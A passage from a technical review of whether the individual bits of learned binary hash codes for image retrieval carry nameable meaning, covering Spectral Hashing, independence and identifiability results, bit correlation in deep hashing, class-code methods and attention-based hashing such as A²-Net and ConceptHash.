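Each bit is on half the time, and any two of them show all four combinations equally often, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet any two bits determine the remaining one. Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2015), in *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets*, measure this kind of dependence with the total correlation,

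$$C(Y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(Y_k)-H(Y),$$

which adds up the entropies of the single bits and subtracts the entropy of the whole code. It is zero only if the bits are independent. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1, so one of the three bits is wasted.

If the first bit means "outdoors", the second means "contains an animal", and the third is on when exactly one of the first two is on, then the third bit marks outdoor scenes without animals and indoor scenes with them, a grouping that has no short name.

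The waste can be much larger. Six independent fair bits have 63 different XOR combinations (counting the six bits), and all 63 are balanced and uncorrelated with each other. A 63-bit code made of these combinations would satisfy both of Spectral Hashing's requirements perfectly but use only 64 profiles.

### How Spectral Hashing finds its bits

With bits written as −1 and 1, the full problem is

$$\min \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\in\{-1,1\}^K,\quad \sum_i y_i=0,\quad \frac1n\sum_i y_iy_i^{\top}=I,$$

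where $W_{ij}$ is large for similar items and $n$ is the number of items. The condition that the codes sum to zero makes every bit balanced. The last condition makes the average product of any two different bits zero, which for balanced bits means that they are uncorrelated.

Even a single bit is hard to optimise. The items form a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins every two points, weighted by the items' similarity. A balanced bit splits the points in half, and its loss is proportional to the total weight of the lines it cuts. Finding the balanced cut with the lowest total weight is NP-hard.

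Weiss and colleagues therefore dropped the condition that the values be −1 or 1, which leaves a problem with a standard solution. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each item's total similarity to all the others. The best real-valued scores are the eigenvectors of $D-W$ with the smallest eigenvalues, excluding one that gives every item the same score. Thresholding these scores at zero gives the bits.

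This only provides codes for the training items. The usual way to extend eigenvectors to a new item takes as long as comparing it with the entire collection, which defeats the purpose of hashing. Weiss and colleagues got around this by assuming that the data fill a box evenly, with the sides of the box along the principal components. For a side that runs from 0 to $L$, the solutions are known waves:

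$$\Phi_k(x)=\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}+\frac{k\pi x}{L}\Big),\qquad \lambda_k=1-e^{-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\left(\frac{k\pi}{L}\right)^2}.$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of times the wave crosses zero. The algorithm lists the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ for all sides, keeps the $K$ smallest, and thresholds the corresponding waves.

Since $\lambda_k$ grows with $k/L$, long sides get several bits before short ones get any. Suppose the box has sides of length 10, 6 and 4. The first bit cuts the side of length 10 in half, and the second does the same to the side of length 6. The third is a wave of frequency 2 along the longest side, and the fourth cuts the shortest side. Of the first six bits, three lie along the longest side.

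In two or more dimensions, the relaxed problem also has solutions that multiply a wave along one dimension by a wave along another. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so thresholding one of these solutions gives the XOR of two bits that the code may already contain, or its complement. Weiss and colleagues therefore left these solutions out, but acknowledged that other dependencies among three or more bits may remain.

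### Stripes on a line

Suppose that photographs differ only in brightness and are spread evenly from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). The first four waves give these bits:

| Frequency | The bit is on for brightness |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 1/2 |
| 2 | below 1/4, or above 3/4 |
| 3 | below 1/6, or from 1/2 to 5/6 |
| 4 | below 1/8, from 3/8 to 5/8, or above 7/8 |

All four bits are on for exactly half of the photographs. The first means "dark". The second could be read as "extreme brightness", but describing the fourth takes a list of ranges. Each higher frequency adds another stripe.

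The waves are uncorrelated, but thresholding them can produce correlated bits. The bits with frequencies 1 and 3 have a phi of −0.33, and the first three bits use only six of the eight possible profiles. If the code keeps only frequencies that are powers of two, the bits are fully independent. Those with frequencies 1, 2 and 4, for example, have eight profiles that each cover one eighth of the line. Weiss and colleagues tried this restriction, but it did not improve retrieval significantly, and it doesn't make the bits easier to name.

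The stripes result more from requiring balanced, uncorrelated bits than from the waves. A single cut along a component is balanced only at the median, so each component can supply only one balanced "more or less than" bit. Dropping the balance requirement doesn't allow a second, because any two single cuts on the same component are correlated. For example, "dark" (below 1/2) and "very dark" (below 1/4) have a phi of 0.58, because every very dark photograph is also dark. A code with uncorrelated bits therefore can't contain an ordinary scale of the kind people use for size, age or brightness.

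A real collection has many components, and if several are similar in length, many bits of a short code will be single cuts. This may partly explain why people saw a concept in about a third of Spectral Hashing's bits on object photographs.

### Two attributes that usually agree

In an invented collection of animals and vehicles, half of the items have wings and half can fly. The two attributes match on 90 percent of items. The exceptions are things like penguins, which have wings but can't fly, and hot-air balloons, which fly without wings.

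| | Can fly | Can't fly |
|---|---|---|
| Has wings | 45% | 5% |
| No wings | 5% | 45% |

Both attributes are balanced, so the balance requirement allows a code to have a bit for each. But the attributes have a phi coefficient of 0.8, so uncorrelated bits can't match both.

Suppose 10 percent of winged items can't fly and 10 percent of wingless items can. If one bit means "has wings", no second bit computed from wings and flight alone can be both uncorrelated with it and balanced, meaning on for half of all items. To be uncorrelated, the second bit must be on for the same share of winged and wingless items. Within each group it can only separate items that fly from items that don't, so that share must be 0, 10, 90 or 100 percent, never 50. At 0 or 100 percent, the bit never changes. At 10 percent it means "exactly one of wings and flight", and at 90 percent it means "both or neither".

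A balanced second bit has to use other information, for instance whether the photograph was taken outdoors. It can still lean towards "can fly", but only slightly. Two balanced, uncorrelated bits disagree on half of all items, while the two attributes disagree on only a tenth. If the first bit differs from "has wings" on a share $m_1$ of the items and the second differs from "can fly" on a share $m_2$, then

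$$0.5\;\le\; m_1+0.1+m_2,$$

so the two bits together must have mismatches on at least 40 percent of items. With balanced bits and attributes, phi is $1-2m$. If the first bit matches "has wings" perfectly, the second can reach a phi of at most 0.2 with "can fly". If they share the mismatches equally, each can reach 0.6, and then neither name is a good one.

Without the balance requirement, the code can contain the bits "has wings" and "has exactly one of wings and flight". These are independent, because the second is on for 10 percent of the items with wings and 10 percent of those without. Together they determine whether an item can fly. But the second bit is on for penguins and hot-air balloons and off for nearly everything else, which is a different concept from "can fly".

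If "has wings" and "can fly" are independent and each is true half the time, then "can fly" and "exactly one of wings and flight" are also independent. A method that looks only for independence would have no basis for choosing one pair over the other.

### The hope that independence reveals causes

A much older line of work treats independence as a way to find meaningful units. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) starts with an animal that has to learn what predicts a reward. To tell whether an event is a good predictor, the animal has to know how often the event happens anyway. If the elements of its internal code are independent, it can calculate this for any combination of them. For example, if 10 percent of things are red and 20 percent are round, it can calculate that 2 percent are both without having counted them. A related paper, *Unsupervised Learning*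 (Barlow, 1989), argues that independent elements make it possible to learn associations with logical combinations of elements as well as with single ones.

Researchers call a code with independent bits factorial, because the probability of a whole profile is the product of the probabilities of its bits. A recoding that loses no information leaves the entropy of the whole code unchanged, so minimising the total correlation is the same as minimising the sum of the individual bits' entropies. This is Barlow's minimum entropy principle. Painsky and colleagues point out that the best code is never unique, because reordering or flipping its bits gives an equally good one.

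Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way to train a neural network towards such codes. Each code unit has its own predictor, a small network that estimates the unit's value from all the other units. Both are trained on the same quantity,

$$V=\frac12\sum_i\sum_p\big(P_i^{\,p}-y_i^{\,p}\big)^2,$$

where $y_i^{\,p}$ is the value of unit $i$ for input $p$ and $P_i^{\,p}$ is the prediction. Training changes the predictors to make $V$ smaller and the code units to make it larger. The predictors need a hidden layer, because a purely linear one can't detect a unit that is the XOR of two others.

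Schmidhuber expected independence to make units pick out "abstract concepts". When several objects move independently in an image, neighbouring pixels of the same object are correlated, so a factorial code can't spread them over different units. It could have separate units for the position of each object. This is a good reason to expect independent units to be meaningful when the world consists of independent parts. But the experiments didn't test this, because they used no images and at most 16 different input patterns.

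One of those experiments shows how independence can conflict with balance. Schmidhuber compared two possible codes for four inputs that occurred with unequal frequencies.

| Input | Frequency | Factorial code | Other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/9 | 11 | 01 |
| b | 2/9 | 01 | 00 |
| c | 2/9 | 10 | 10 |
| d | 4/9 | 00 | 11 |

In the factorial code, each bit is on for a third of the inputs. In the other code, the second bit is on for five ninths of the inputs, the closest to half that a two-against-two split of them allows. That code's bits are dependent, though, with a total correlation of 0.07. Training found a factorial code in seven of ten runs.

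Bits can be both exactly balanced and fully independent only if every profile is equally common. In a collection of a million items, hash codes of 20 or more bits can't fully meet both requirements, because 20 bits already have more than a million possible profiles.

Barlow later wrote, in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), that his original idea had put too much weight on compression. Compressed codes tend to have many units that are on often and about equally often. No unit is then on only for one kind of event, so no unit can be used to count that event without also counting others. He concluded that a good code should make regularities in the input explicit instead of removing them. Balanced hash bits are hard for a person to read for much the same reason.

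### What independence can identify

A well-known theorem limits what independence can reveal. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider two or more independent factors with a joint probability density. They prove that there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix the factors so that

- every new variable depends on every old factor, and
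- the new variables have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.

Rotating a round Gaussian cloud mixes its variables without changing their distribution. The theorem shows that a similar mixing is possible for any density of this kind, including flat ones that a rotation would change. If a generative model with the original factors explains the data, so does one with the mixed variables, and no method that uses only the data can determine which is right.

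The theorem doesn't rule out success on data with helpful structure, but Locatello and colleagues found little sign of it when they trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven image collections. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels.

As stated, the theorem doesn't cover binary variables, which have neither a density nor the partial derivatives that the proof uses. But a similar result for balanced bits follows from counting. If K bits are independent and balanced, all $2^K$ profiles are equally common, so any rearrangement of the profiles gives new bits that are also independent and balanced. There are $(2^K)!$ rearrangements, and only $K!\cdot 2^K$ of them merely reorder or flip bits.

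| Bits | Rearrangements of the profiles | Those that only reorder or flip bits | Really different codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 40,320 | 48 | 840 |
| 4 | about 21 trillion | 384 | about 54 billion |

Even when nameable, independent, balanced attributes generate the data, 840 different three-bit codes have independent, balanced bits, and only one of them consists of those attributes.

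Bits that aren't balanced are much easier to recover. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, studied independent bits that a reversible set of XORs has mixed. He proved that the original bits can be recovered, up to their order, if and only if none of them is balanced. The reason is that XOR brings bits closer to balance. If two independent bits are on for shares $p$ and $q$ of the items, their XOR is on for a share $s$ with

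$$1-2s=(1-2p)(1-2q).$$

If two independent bits are on 20 and 30 percent of the time, their XOR is on 38 percent of the time, so the original bits are the least balanced combinations. If one of the bits is on exactly half the time, the XOR is too, and balance can't distinguish it from that bit. This happens in the wings and flight example because "has wings" is balanced. Yeredor also proved that if no source is balanced, mixtures that are independent in pairs must be fully independent, so in this setting the three-coin problem arises only because the coins are fair.

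Painsky and colleagues dropped the assumption that the bits were mixed by XOR. If some recoding makes the bits independent, their method can use the sorted list of profile frequencies to work out how often each bit is on. When no two profiles are equally common, it can also match each original profile to its recoded version. They warn that the method is fragile because it needs accurate frequencies for every profile. *Linear Independent Component Analysis over Finite Fields* points to a further problem.

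That 2018 paper reports that a suitable recoding can, on average, bring the sum of the bits' entropies within a small constant of its minimum. Nearly independent bits are therefore weak evidence that the data have independent causes.

The larger obstacle is that named attributes aren't independent. They could still result from independent hidden causes, for instance if an attribute is present whenever at least one of several causes is. But *Binary Independent Component Analysis with OR Mixtures* (2010) shows that such mixtures can't produce every pattern of correlation. They can't produce two attributes that tend to exclude each other, such as "bald" and "bangs". Where the mixtures do fit, the paper's method recovers the hidden causes, which may have no names.

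Later theorems instead recover correlated binary factors by restricting which observed variables depend on which factors. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, allow the factors to influence each other in any way, as long as every combination of factor values sometimes occurs. For K factors, their main condition requires two separate sets of K observed variables. In each set, the first variable depends on one factor, and each later variable depends on one new factor and possibly on earlier ones. The data then determine the factors, up to their order and the choice of which value to call 1. Lee and Gu also prove that recovery is impossible in general if a factor affects fewer than three observed variables.

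This condition suits an exam, where each question tests a few skills. It may suit some word counts, if certain words depend on only one or two topics. It seems a poor fit for photographs, where nearly every pixel can depend on nearly every attribute.

Without enough structure of this kind, data may determine the profiles but not the bits. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives a model with four binary factors and 12 observed variables. Its 16 profiles can be rearranged in a way that does more than reorder the factors but leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The proof in *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) likewise first recovers the profiles in an unknown arrangement, one of $(2^q)!$ for $q$ bits, and needs further conditions to identify each bit.

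### How correlated trained bits are

The bits in many trained codes are substantially correlated. In *On Trivial Solution and High Correlation Problems in Deep Supervised Hashing*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues measured the average absolute correlation between bits in deep networks trained on similarity labels. It was 0.92 with a loss that compares pairs of images, and 0.52 with a loss that compares an image with a similar image and a dissimilar image.

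The simplest versions of these losses are sums with one term per bit, all of the same form, so copying the best bit into every other position never increases the loss. A margin in the loss removes this exact solution, but training still ends up close to it. Spectral Hashing's constraint would prevent the copying, but it involves the whole collection, while a deep network trains on small batches.

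Guo and colleagues reduced the correlation by building the code from 16-bit pieces. They trained a separate network for each piece on a different half of the training images, but the networks shared their early layers. The table compares this method with a single network on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Retrieval scores are mean average precision on a 100-point scale.

| Code length | Correlation: one network | Correlation: separate pieces | Retrieval: one network | Retrieval: separate pieces |
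|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.38 | 0.17 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| 64 bits | 0.52 | 0.21 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| 96 bits | 0.64 | 0.23 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| 128 bits | 0.73 | 0.25 | 56.1 | 60.8 |

With a single network, the extra bits mostly repeat what the code already contains, so a count of readable bits can overstate how many readable distinctions the code makes. If 40 bits of a 128-bit code all fit the name "has stripes", the code has one readable distinction and 39 near-copies of it. Low pairwise correlations don't guarantee that bits are independent, because a bit that is the XOR of two others can be uncorrelated with each of them even though the two together determine it.

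Correlation between bits doesn't always harm retrieval. Carreira-Perpiñán and Raziperchikolaei (2016), in *An Ensemble Diversity Approach to Supervised Binary Hashing*, trained each bit separately, with no loss term pushing it to differ from the others. Identical training would produce identical bits, so they tried three ways of varying it: different random starts, different subsets of the features, and different training items. Giving each bit its own sample of items worked best. This clearly beat a method that optimised all the bits together, and precision was still rising at 200 bits.

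The researchers then checked whether the bits had become uncorrelated without being forced to. They averaged the product of every two bits, written as −1 and 1, over two image collections. The averages were spread much more widely around zero than those of random vectors, and the researchers concluded that good codes don't need a constraint that makes bits uncorrelated. But part of the separately trained code's advantage came from data, because each bit learned from its own 5,000 items, so the whole code drew on many more items than the jointly trained one.

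Bits do have to differ in some way. In a follow-up, *Learning Supervised Binary Hashing*, Raziperchikolaei and Carreira-Perpiñán trained single bits with six optimisation methods of varying quality. Better optimisation made the individual bits more precise but improved the combined code significantly only when the bits were diverse enough.

A designer can therefore allow correlated bits without necessarily losing accuracy, so a code could have one bit for "has wings" and another for "can fly". But neither study looked at what the bits meant. The direct test is to train the same code with and without a decorrelation penalty and compare how well people can tell what each bit means.

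## Codes trained on class labels

In Liu and colleagues' human test, the bits that people most often found meaningful came from PiCoDes, a method that learns from class labels. But class labels record only which photographs belong together, so a code fits them perfectly if each class has its own string of bits, whatever the individual bits stand for.

### Any split of the classes will do

The photographs in CIFAR-10 come from ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. If every photograph in a class gets the same code, each bit divides the ten classes into two groups. There are 511 ways to do this, and 126 of them put five classes in each group. Four well-chosen bits are enough to give each class a different code.

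The collection has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so none of the 126 even splits separates animals from vehicles, the division most people would think of first. A bit that is on for five kinds of animal and off for the sixth and the vehicles comes close, and its phi with "is an animal" is 0.82. If the sixth animal is the bird, the bit is on for cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses, so "has four legs" is another good name for it. Most of the 126 splits are much harder to name.

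A common loss for class labels compares codes in pairs. With bits written as −1 and 1, multiplying two K-bit codes position by position and adding up the products gives K if the codes are identical and −K if they are opposite. The loss is the squared difference between this sum and a target, which is K for two photographs of the same class and −K for two photographs of different classes. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that each has a single code. Let $c_a$ be the list of values that bit $a$ takes over the classes, and $s_a$ the sum of that list. Apart from a constant, the loss is then proportional to

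$$\sum_{a\neq b}(c_a\cdot c_b)^2+2K\sum_a s_a^2.$$

The second sum is zero when each bit is on for half of the classes, and the first is zero when those balanced bits are also uncorrelated. These are the same two requirements as in Spectral Hashing. Neither sum depends on which class gets which code. If frogs and trucks swap codes, the loss stays the same, but the bit for "has four legs" is now on for trucks and off for frogs.

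The loss also penalises bits that encode attributes that vary within a class. Cars come in many colours, so a bit for "red" would differ between photographs of cars, and every pair that differed would raise the loss. A bit could plausibly encode an attribute only if nearly all members of a class share it.

So the labels themselves don't make nameable bits more likely. But a network has to compute the bits from photographs, and some splits may be easier to compute than others.

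### Named and arbitrary splits

Long before deep hashing, researchers compared bits that split classes by a nameable property with bits that split them arbitrarily. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri (1995) gave each class a binary code and trained one classifier to predict each bit. They classified a new item by predicting its bits and choosing the class with the nearest code. If the class codes are far enough apart, this choice is still correct when a few classifiers are wrong.

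They illustrate this with two codes for handwritten digits. One has six bits with names such as "contains a vertical line" and "contains a closed curve". In this code, 4 and 5 differ only in "contains a curve open to the left", so one wrong bit can turn one digit into the other. The other code has 15 bits, chosen only for the distances they produce between the digits' codes. Any two digits differ in at least seven bits, so the code tolerates up to three wrong bits.

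Three of those 15 bits are readable anyway. The first is on for even digits, the eighth for 1 to 5, and the last for every digit except 1. Anyone who can read digits could apply these descriptions. The other 12 bits have no such obvious names (the second, for instance, is on for 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9). All three descriptions refer to the digit's value, not its shape, and people have many names for sets of numbers but far fewer for sets of, say, bird species.

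Dietterich and Bakiri then tested both kinds of code on a program that learns to pronounce English words letter by letter. An earlier project had designed a code with meaningful bits for this task. The table gives the percentage of letters the program pronounced correctly.

| Code for the sounds and stresses | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful bits | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| One bit per class | 68.6 | 72.9 |
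| Error-correcting code with arbitrary bits | 74.3 | 74.9 |

The meaningful bits did worst, although the neural network's gap between the top two rows was small enough to be due to chance. Dietterich and Bakiri attribute the result to the distances between codes. Designers of meaningful codes often add a bit just to tell two classes apart, and the codes for those classes then differ only in that bit. This suggests that a longer code with many more meaningful bits might have done better, but they didn't try one.

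Arbitrary bits were also harder to learn. For the sounds, the decision trees for bits of the error-correcting code averaged 901 leaves, compared with 61 for bits that each pick out a single sound.

Evron, Onn and colleagues measured how much the choice of split matters in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes* (2023). They trained a simple classifier on every possible split of the classes in each of three ten-class datasets, including CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They then combined these classifiers to test all 3.6 million ways of assigning a fixed set of ten codes to the ten classes.

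With one 8-bit code for the digits, accuracy ranged from about 77 percent for the worst assignment of codes to classes to 88.5 percent for the best. Dietterich and Bakiri had seen almost no difference between assignments, but they had tried only five random ones. The best assignments gave similar codes to similar classes, which made the splits easier to learn.

A network that learns its own class codes should tend towards splits that keep similar-looking classes together, and those splits are more likely to have names. This is the best reason to expect some readable bits from class labels. The tendency is probably weaker in deep networks, because Evron and colleagues used linear classifiers on raw pixels for both image collections, and a deep network can learn many splits that a linear classifier can't.

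### High retrieval scores without meaningful bits

Papers on hashing with class labels usually rely on retrieval scores. *How should we evaluate supervised hashing?* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2016) showed that the standard test has a trivial solution. The test counts a result as correct if it has the same label as the query, and the queries come from the classes used in training. The best strategy is therefore to predict the query's class and return everything with that label.

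A system can do this by storing only the class number of each photograph, which takes four bits for ten classes. On CIFAR-10, these 4-bit codes had a mean average precision of 87.0, compared with 62.1 for a deep hashing method with 48 bits. Part of this gap may come from a better network. But when both methods used the same type of hand-designed features, the 4-bit codes still scored 73.0, compared with 71.2 for the best published hashing method, which used 128 bits. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 10-bit codes scored 66.4, compared with 62.0 for 128 bits.

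The meaning of each bit in a class number depends on how the classes are numbered. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, starting with 0 for airplanes. In binary, the last bit is 1 for automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. This is one of 126 ways to split the ten classes into two equal groups, and it reflects only the alphabetical order of their names. A code made of such bits can beat the published methods, so a high score on the standard test is not evidence that individual bits have a visual meaning.

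Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed keeping a quarter of the classes out of training and searching only among those. A bit for "has wings" would still be useful there, much more so than the number of a known class. But a method can do well on this test without learning attributes. In their own trial, the best features were a classifier's probabilities for the known classes. A description such as "somewhat like a horse, a little like a deer" was apparently enough to find other photographs of an unfamiliar animal.

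### Class codes chosen in advance

Some later methods don't learn the class codes at all. *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval* (2019) takes them from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half of their positions. The construction starts with a single 1 and repeatedly doubles the table:

$$H_{2n}=\begin{pmatrix}H_n & H_n\\ H_n & -H_n\end{pmatrix}.$$

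For four classes, with −1 written as 0, this gives the following codes:

| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| Gull | 1111 |
| Tern | 1010 |
| Fire engine | 1100 |
| Bus | 1001 |

The third bit means "is a bird". One of the bits had to separate the birds from the other classes, because four classes can be split evenly in only three ways and the code contains all three. Sixteen classes can be split evenly in 6,435 ways, and a 16-bit code contains 15 of them (its first bit is always on). If the designer assigns the rows to the classes at random, the chance that one of the bits separates eight animals from eight vehicles is 1 in 429.

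A careful assignment of codes to classes would help only a few bits. *Instance-weighted Central Similarity for Multi-label Image Retrieval* (2021) recommends Hadamard matrices for the balance and independence of their rows and columns, but the columns are independent only in pairs. In the 16-bit code, 15 bits vary, and 11 of them are XORs of some of the other four, or the opposites of such XORs. Those 11 would probably lack short names even if the other four had them.

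The matrix also has only as many rows as there are bits. When there are more classes than bits, the designer can add the opposite of each row. When there are more than twice as many classes as bits, these methods choose each bit of the class codes at random, with equal probability.

In training, each bit is a separate yes/no task, as in error-correcting output codes. The designer therefore has a full list of the classes for which each bit should be on. For CIFAR-10, a person could learn this list and use it to predict the bit for new photographs. For 200 bird species, the list would have about 100 entries, and people would be unlikely to work it out from the photographs.

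Preset codes also lose information about how classes are related. The *ConceptHash* paper compares several methods on photographs of 200 bird species, using 64-bit codes. When only the same species counted as correct, the Hadamard method scored 78.2 and an older method that learns from triplets of photographs scored 27.9. When any species from the same family counted, the older method did better, scoring 39.5 to the Hadamard method's 35.3. Related birds tend to share visible traits, so if most bits of the preset codes stood for such traits, the codes should have been much better at finding relatives.

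Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Hashing with Semantic Hash Centers for Image Retrieval*, address this by placing the class codes according to similarity. They first train an ordinary classifier and look at the probabilities it gives to wrong classes. If photographs of leopards get a relatively high probability of being tigers, for example, the two classes count as similar. They then search for class codes $h_i$, again written with −1 and 1, that minimise

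$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(S_{ij}-\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{K}\Big)^2+\mu\sum_{i\neq j}h_i\cdot h_j,$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of classes $i$ and $j$, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the search pushes codes apart in general. Any two codes must also be at least a set distance apart, so that similar classes don't become indistinguishable.

For 100 classes and 32 bits, this reduced the mismatch between class similarities and code similarities to 0.027, from 0.070 with an earlier method that only keeps codes apart. The smallest distance between two codes was 10 with both methods. With 64 bits, the mismatch fell from 0.053 to 0.032, but the smallest distance also fell, from 32 to 24.

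The distances between these codes therefore have a meaning that people can check. For example, leopards should be closer to tigers than to buses. The formula doesn't constrain single bits this way, since it contains only sums over all K positions. Two classes with a similarity of 0.5 should agree on three quarters of the bits, in any positions, and any of those bits could also be on for buses. Bits that keep related classes together are probably more common here than with random assignment, which should make it somewhat easier to find names for bits. Chen and colleagues evaluated distances and retrieval, but didn't look at single bits.

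An earlier method, *SHOE* (2015), computed the similarity of bird species from lists of their attributes, so its training signal was again a similarity between classes. This similarity combines attributes such as "striped wings" and "hooked beak" into a single number, so the code can't be expected to represent them separately.

### A²-Net: attention, reconstruction and decorrelation

A few methods promise attribute-like bits even though they train only on class labels. The best known is A²-Net, which Wei, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed for collections of closely related classes, such as bird species or aircraft models. They report that its codes correspond strongly to important properties of the objects. It works as follows:

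1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region.
2. A²-Net computes as many attention maps as the code has bits. Each map gives more weight to some regions than to others, and averaging the weighted regions produces one local feature vector per map.
3. It joins these local vectors and a vector for the whole image into one long vector $x$.
4. A matrix $W$ with one row per bit reduces $x$ to K numbers. The sign of each number is a bit.

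The main loss is the pairwise one above, with targets of K and −K. Two more terms are meant to turn the K numbers into attributes. One rewards the network for reconstructing $x$ from these numbers, and the other rewards it for making them uncorrelated.

Neither of these terms singles out nameable attributes. If we leave out a function that squashes the K numbers into the range from −1 to 1, the two terms are

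$$\lVert X-W^{\top}WX\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert VV^{\top}-nI\rVert_F^2,\quad V=WX,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the vectors of $n$ photographs. Replacing $W$ with $RW$, where $R$ is any rotation, leaves both unchanged. This is the same freedom that ITQ has. The squashing function and the pairwise loss do restrict the rotation, but the pairwise loss is indifferent to which classes a bit groups together. Decorrelation can even get in the way, because traits such as a black head and black wings often occur together in birds.

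The attention maps don't give each bit its own part of the object either. There are as many maps as bits, but each row of $W$ combines the local vectors from all the maps with the vector for the whole image. The *ConceptHash* paper also objects that it is hard to tell what any particular bit is based on.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute-Aware Deep Hashing with Self-Consistency for Large-Scale Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*, extended the network after an experiment showed that codes can separate classes while capturing only part of what distinguishes them. They joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, always pairing the same digit with the same class, so that either half was enough to identify the class. They trained 48-bit codes on these images with an ordinary pairwise loss. The codes scored 99.5 when given only the digit half and 21.3 when given only the photograph half.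 They had captured the digits, which are easier to tell apart, and little about the animals and vehicles in the photographs.

A²-Net raised the score for photographs to 23.5, and A²-Net++, an extended version that also has to reconstruct the image, raised it to 29.4. The codes still relied overwhelmingly on the digits. In a real collection, the easy difference might be a background or a dominant colour. A bit based on it could still be readable, but its name might have little to do with the object.

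The evidence that single bits carry meaning consists of pictures. Wei and colleagues chose bits at random and showed photographs that each bit retrieved, with descriptions such as "birds with black and white head in water", "double-winged aircrafts" and "lumpy food". Choosing the bits at random was a good precaution, but the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, showed no photographs with the bit off, and included no randomly generated bits for comparison. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most random directions under similar conditions.

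The pairwise loss pushes each bit to be on for about half of the classes. Very few of the 100 models in the aircraft collection are biplanes, so a bit that is on for about half of the models can't mean "double-winged". Photographs of biplanes may turn the bit on without being typical of the photographs that do.

Wei and colleagues also compared codes with labelled attributes in a large collection of clothing photographs. For each query, they checked how many of its attributes the top 20 results shared, and combined this into a score between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to higher-ranked results. A²-Net++ scored 0.405, A²-Net 0.396 and ITQ 0.296. These scores show that clothes with similar codes share more attributes, but not that any individual bit matches an attribute. ITQ reached almost three quarters of the best score even though each of its bits mixes many features.

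### One learned query per bit

Wang and colleagues changed the part of A²-Net that mixes everything together. Their 2025 method gives each bit its own query, a vector that the network learns during training. The network compares the query with the features of every region in the photograph and averages the regions, giving more weight to those that match. This produces one feature vector $a_i$ for bit $i$. The bit is the sign of

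$$h_i=\frac{a_i}{\lVert a_i\rVert}\cdot w,$$

where $w$ is the same for all bits.

A heat map of the regions that a query selects therefore corresponds to one bit, which is an improvement over A²-Net. An earlier layer has already mixed information between the region features, so the map doesn't show everything the bit depends on. The training signal is still only whether two photographs belong to the same class. The method has no loss term for reconstruction or decorrelation, and relies on the queries' random starting values to make the bits differ.

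At first the method did poorly with short codes. Wang and colleagues trace this to a geometrical limit. With $C$ classes and $n$ bits, where $C$ is larger than $n$, some pair of class codes must have a cosine similarity (ignoring its sign) of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C-n}{n(C-1)}}.$$

For 200 bird species, this is 0.28 with 12 bits and 0.13 with 48. The remedy was to process rearranged copies of each query during training, which gave the network 96 outputs for separating the classes, and to drop the copies afterwards. On the bird photographs, this raised the retrieval score of 12-bit codes from 33.3 to 72.2. The change was not meant to make the bits more meaningful, so the improvement is another example of how better retrieval need not mean more readable bits.

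Wang and colleagues offer much the same evidence as Wei and colleagues that single bits have meaning. They show photographs that a randomly chosen bit retrieves, with names such as "red birds", "long beak" and "fried eggs", and heat maps for several queries. They also report that the 12 queries of a 12-bit code remain different from each other after training, and that the feature vectors from different queries form separate clusters. This shows that the queries extract different information, but not that each bit has a meaning people can recognize, because random hyperplanes also differ from each other and people found no meaning in them.

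Names inferred from the pictures need to be tested. "Red birds" would be easy to check because in some species only the males are red. Male northern cardinals, for instance, are bright red while the females are mostly brown, so a bit that means "red bird" should be on for the males and off for the females. Training on class labels, however, favors the same code for both sexes, since both are cardinals. If the bit is on for both, it stands for a group of species that includes some red ones.

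The bird collection also comes with attribute labels, which *SHOE* used to compare species. One could use them to compute the phi coefficient between each bit and each attribute, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a comparison. They also don't report whether the same bits reappear after training from another random start, which matters especially for a method that depends on random starts for its variety.

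### A block of bits for each part

*ConceptHash* makes the more modest claim that a block of several bits describes one part of the object. Its network is a vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into patches and repeatedly passes information among them. The method adds a few learned vectors, called concept tokens, to the patches. At the end, each token produces one block of the code. A loss term penalises tokens for attending to the same regions, so one may attend to a bird's head and another to its wings.

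The network makes each class code from the name of the class. It adds the name to the phrase "a photo of a", passes the result through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and learns to convert the output into a code. Species with similar names, or similar descriptions in the captions, can therefore start out close together. With 64 bits, the codes scored 67.2 at finding birds of the same family, compared with 53.0 for A²-Net.

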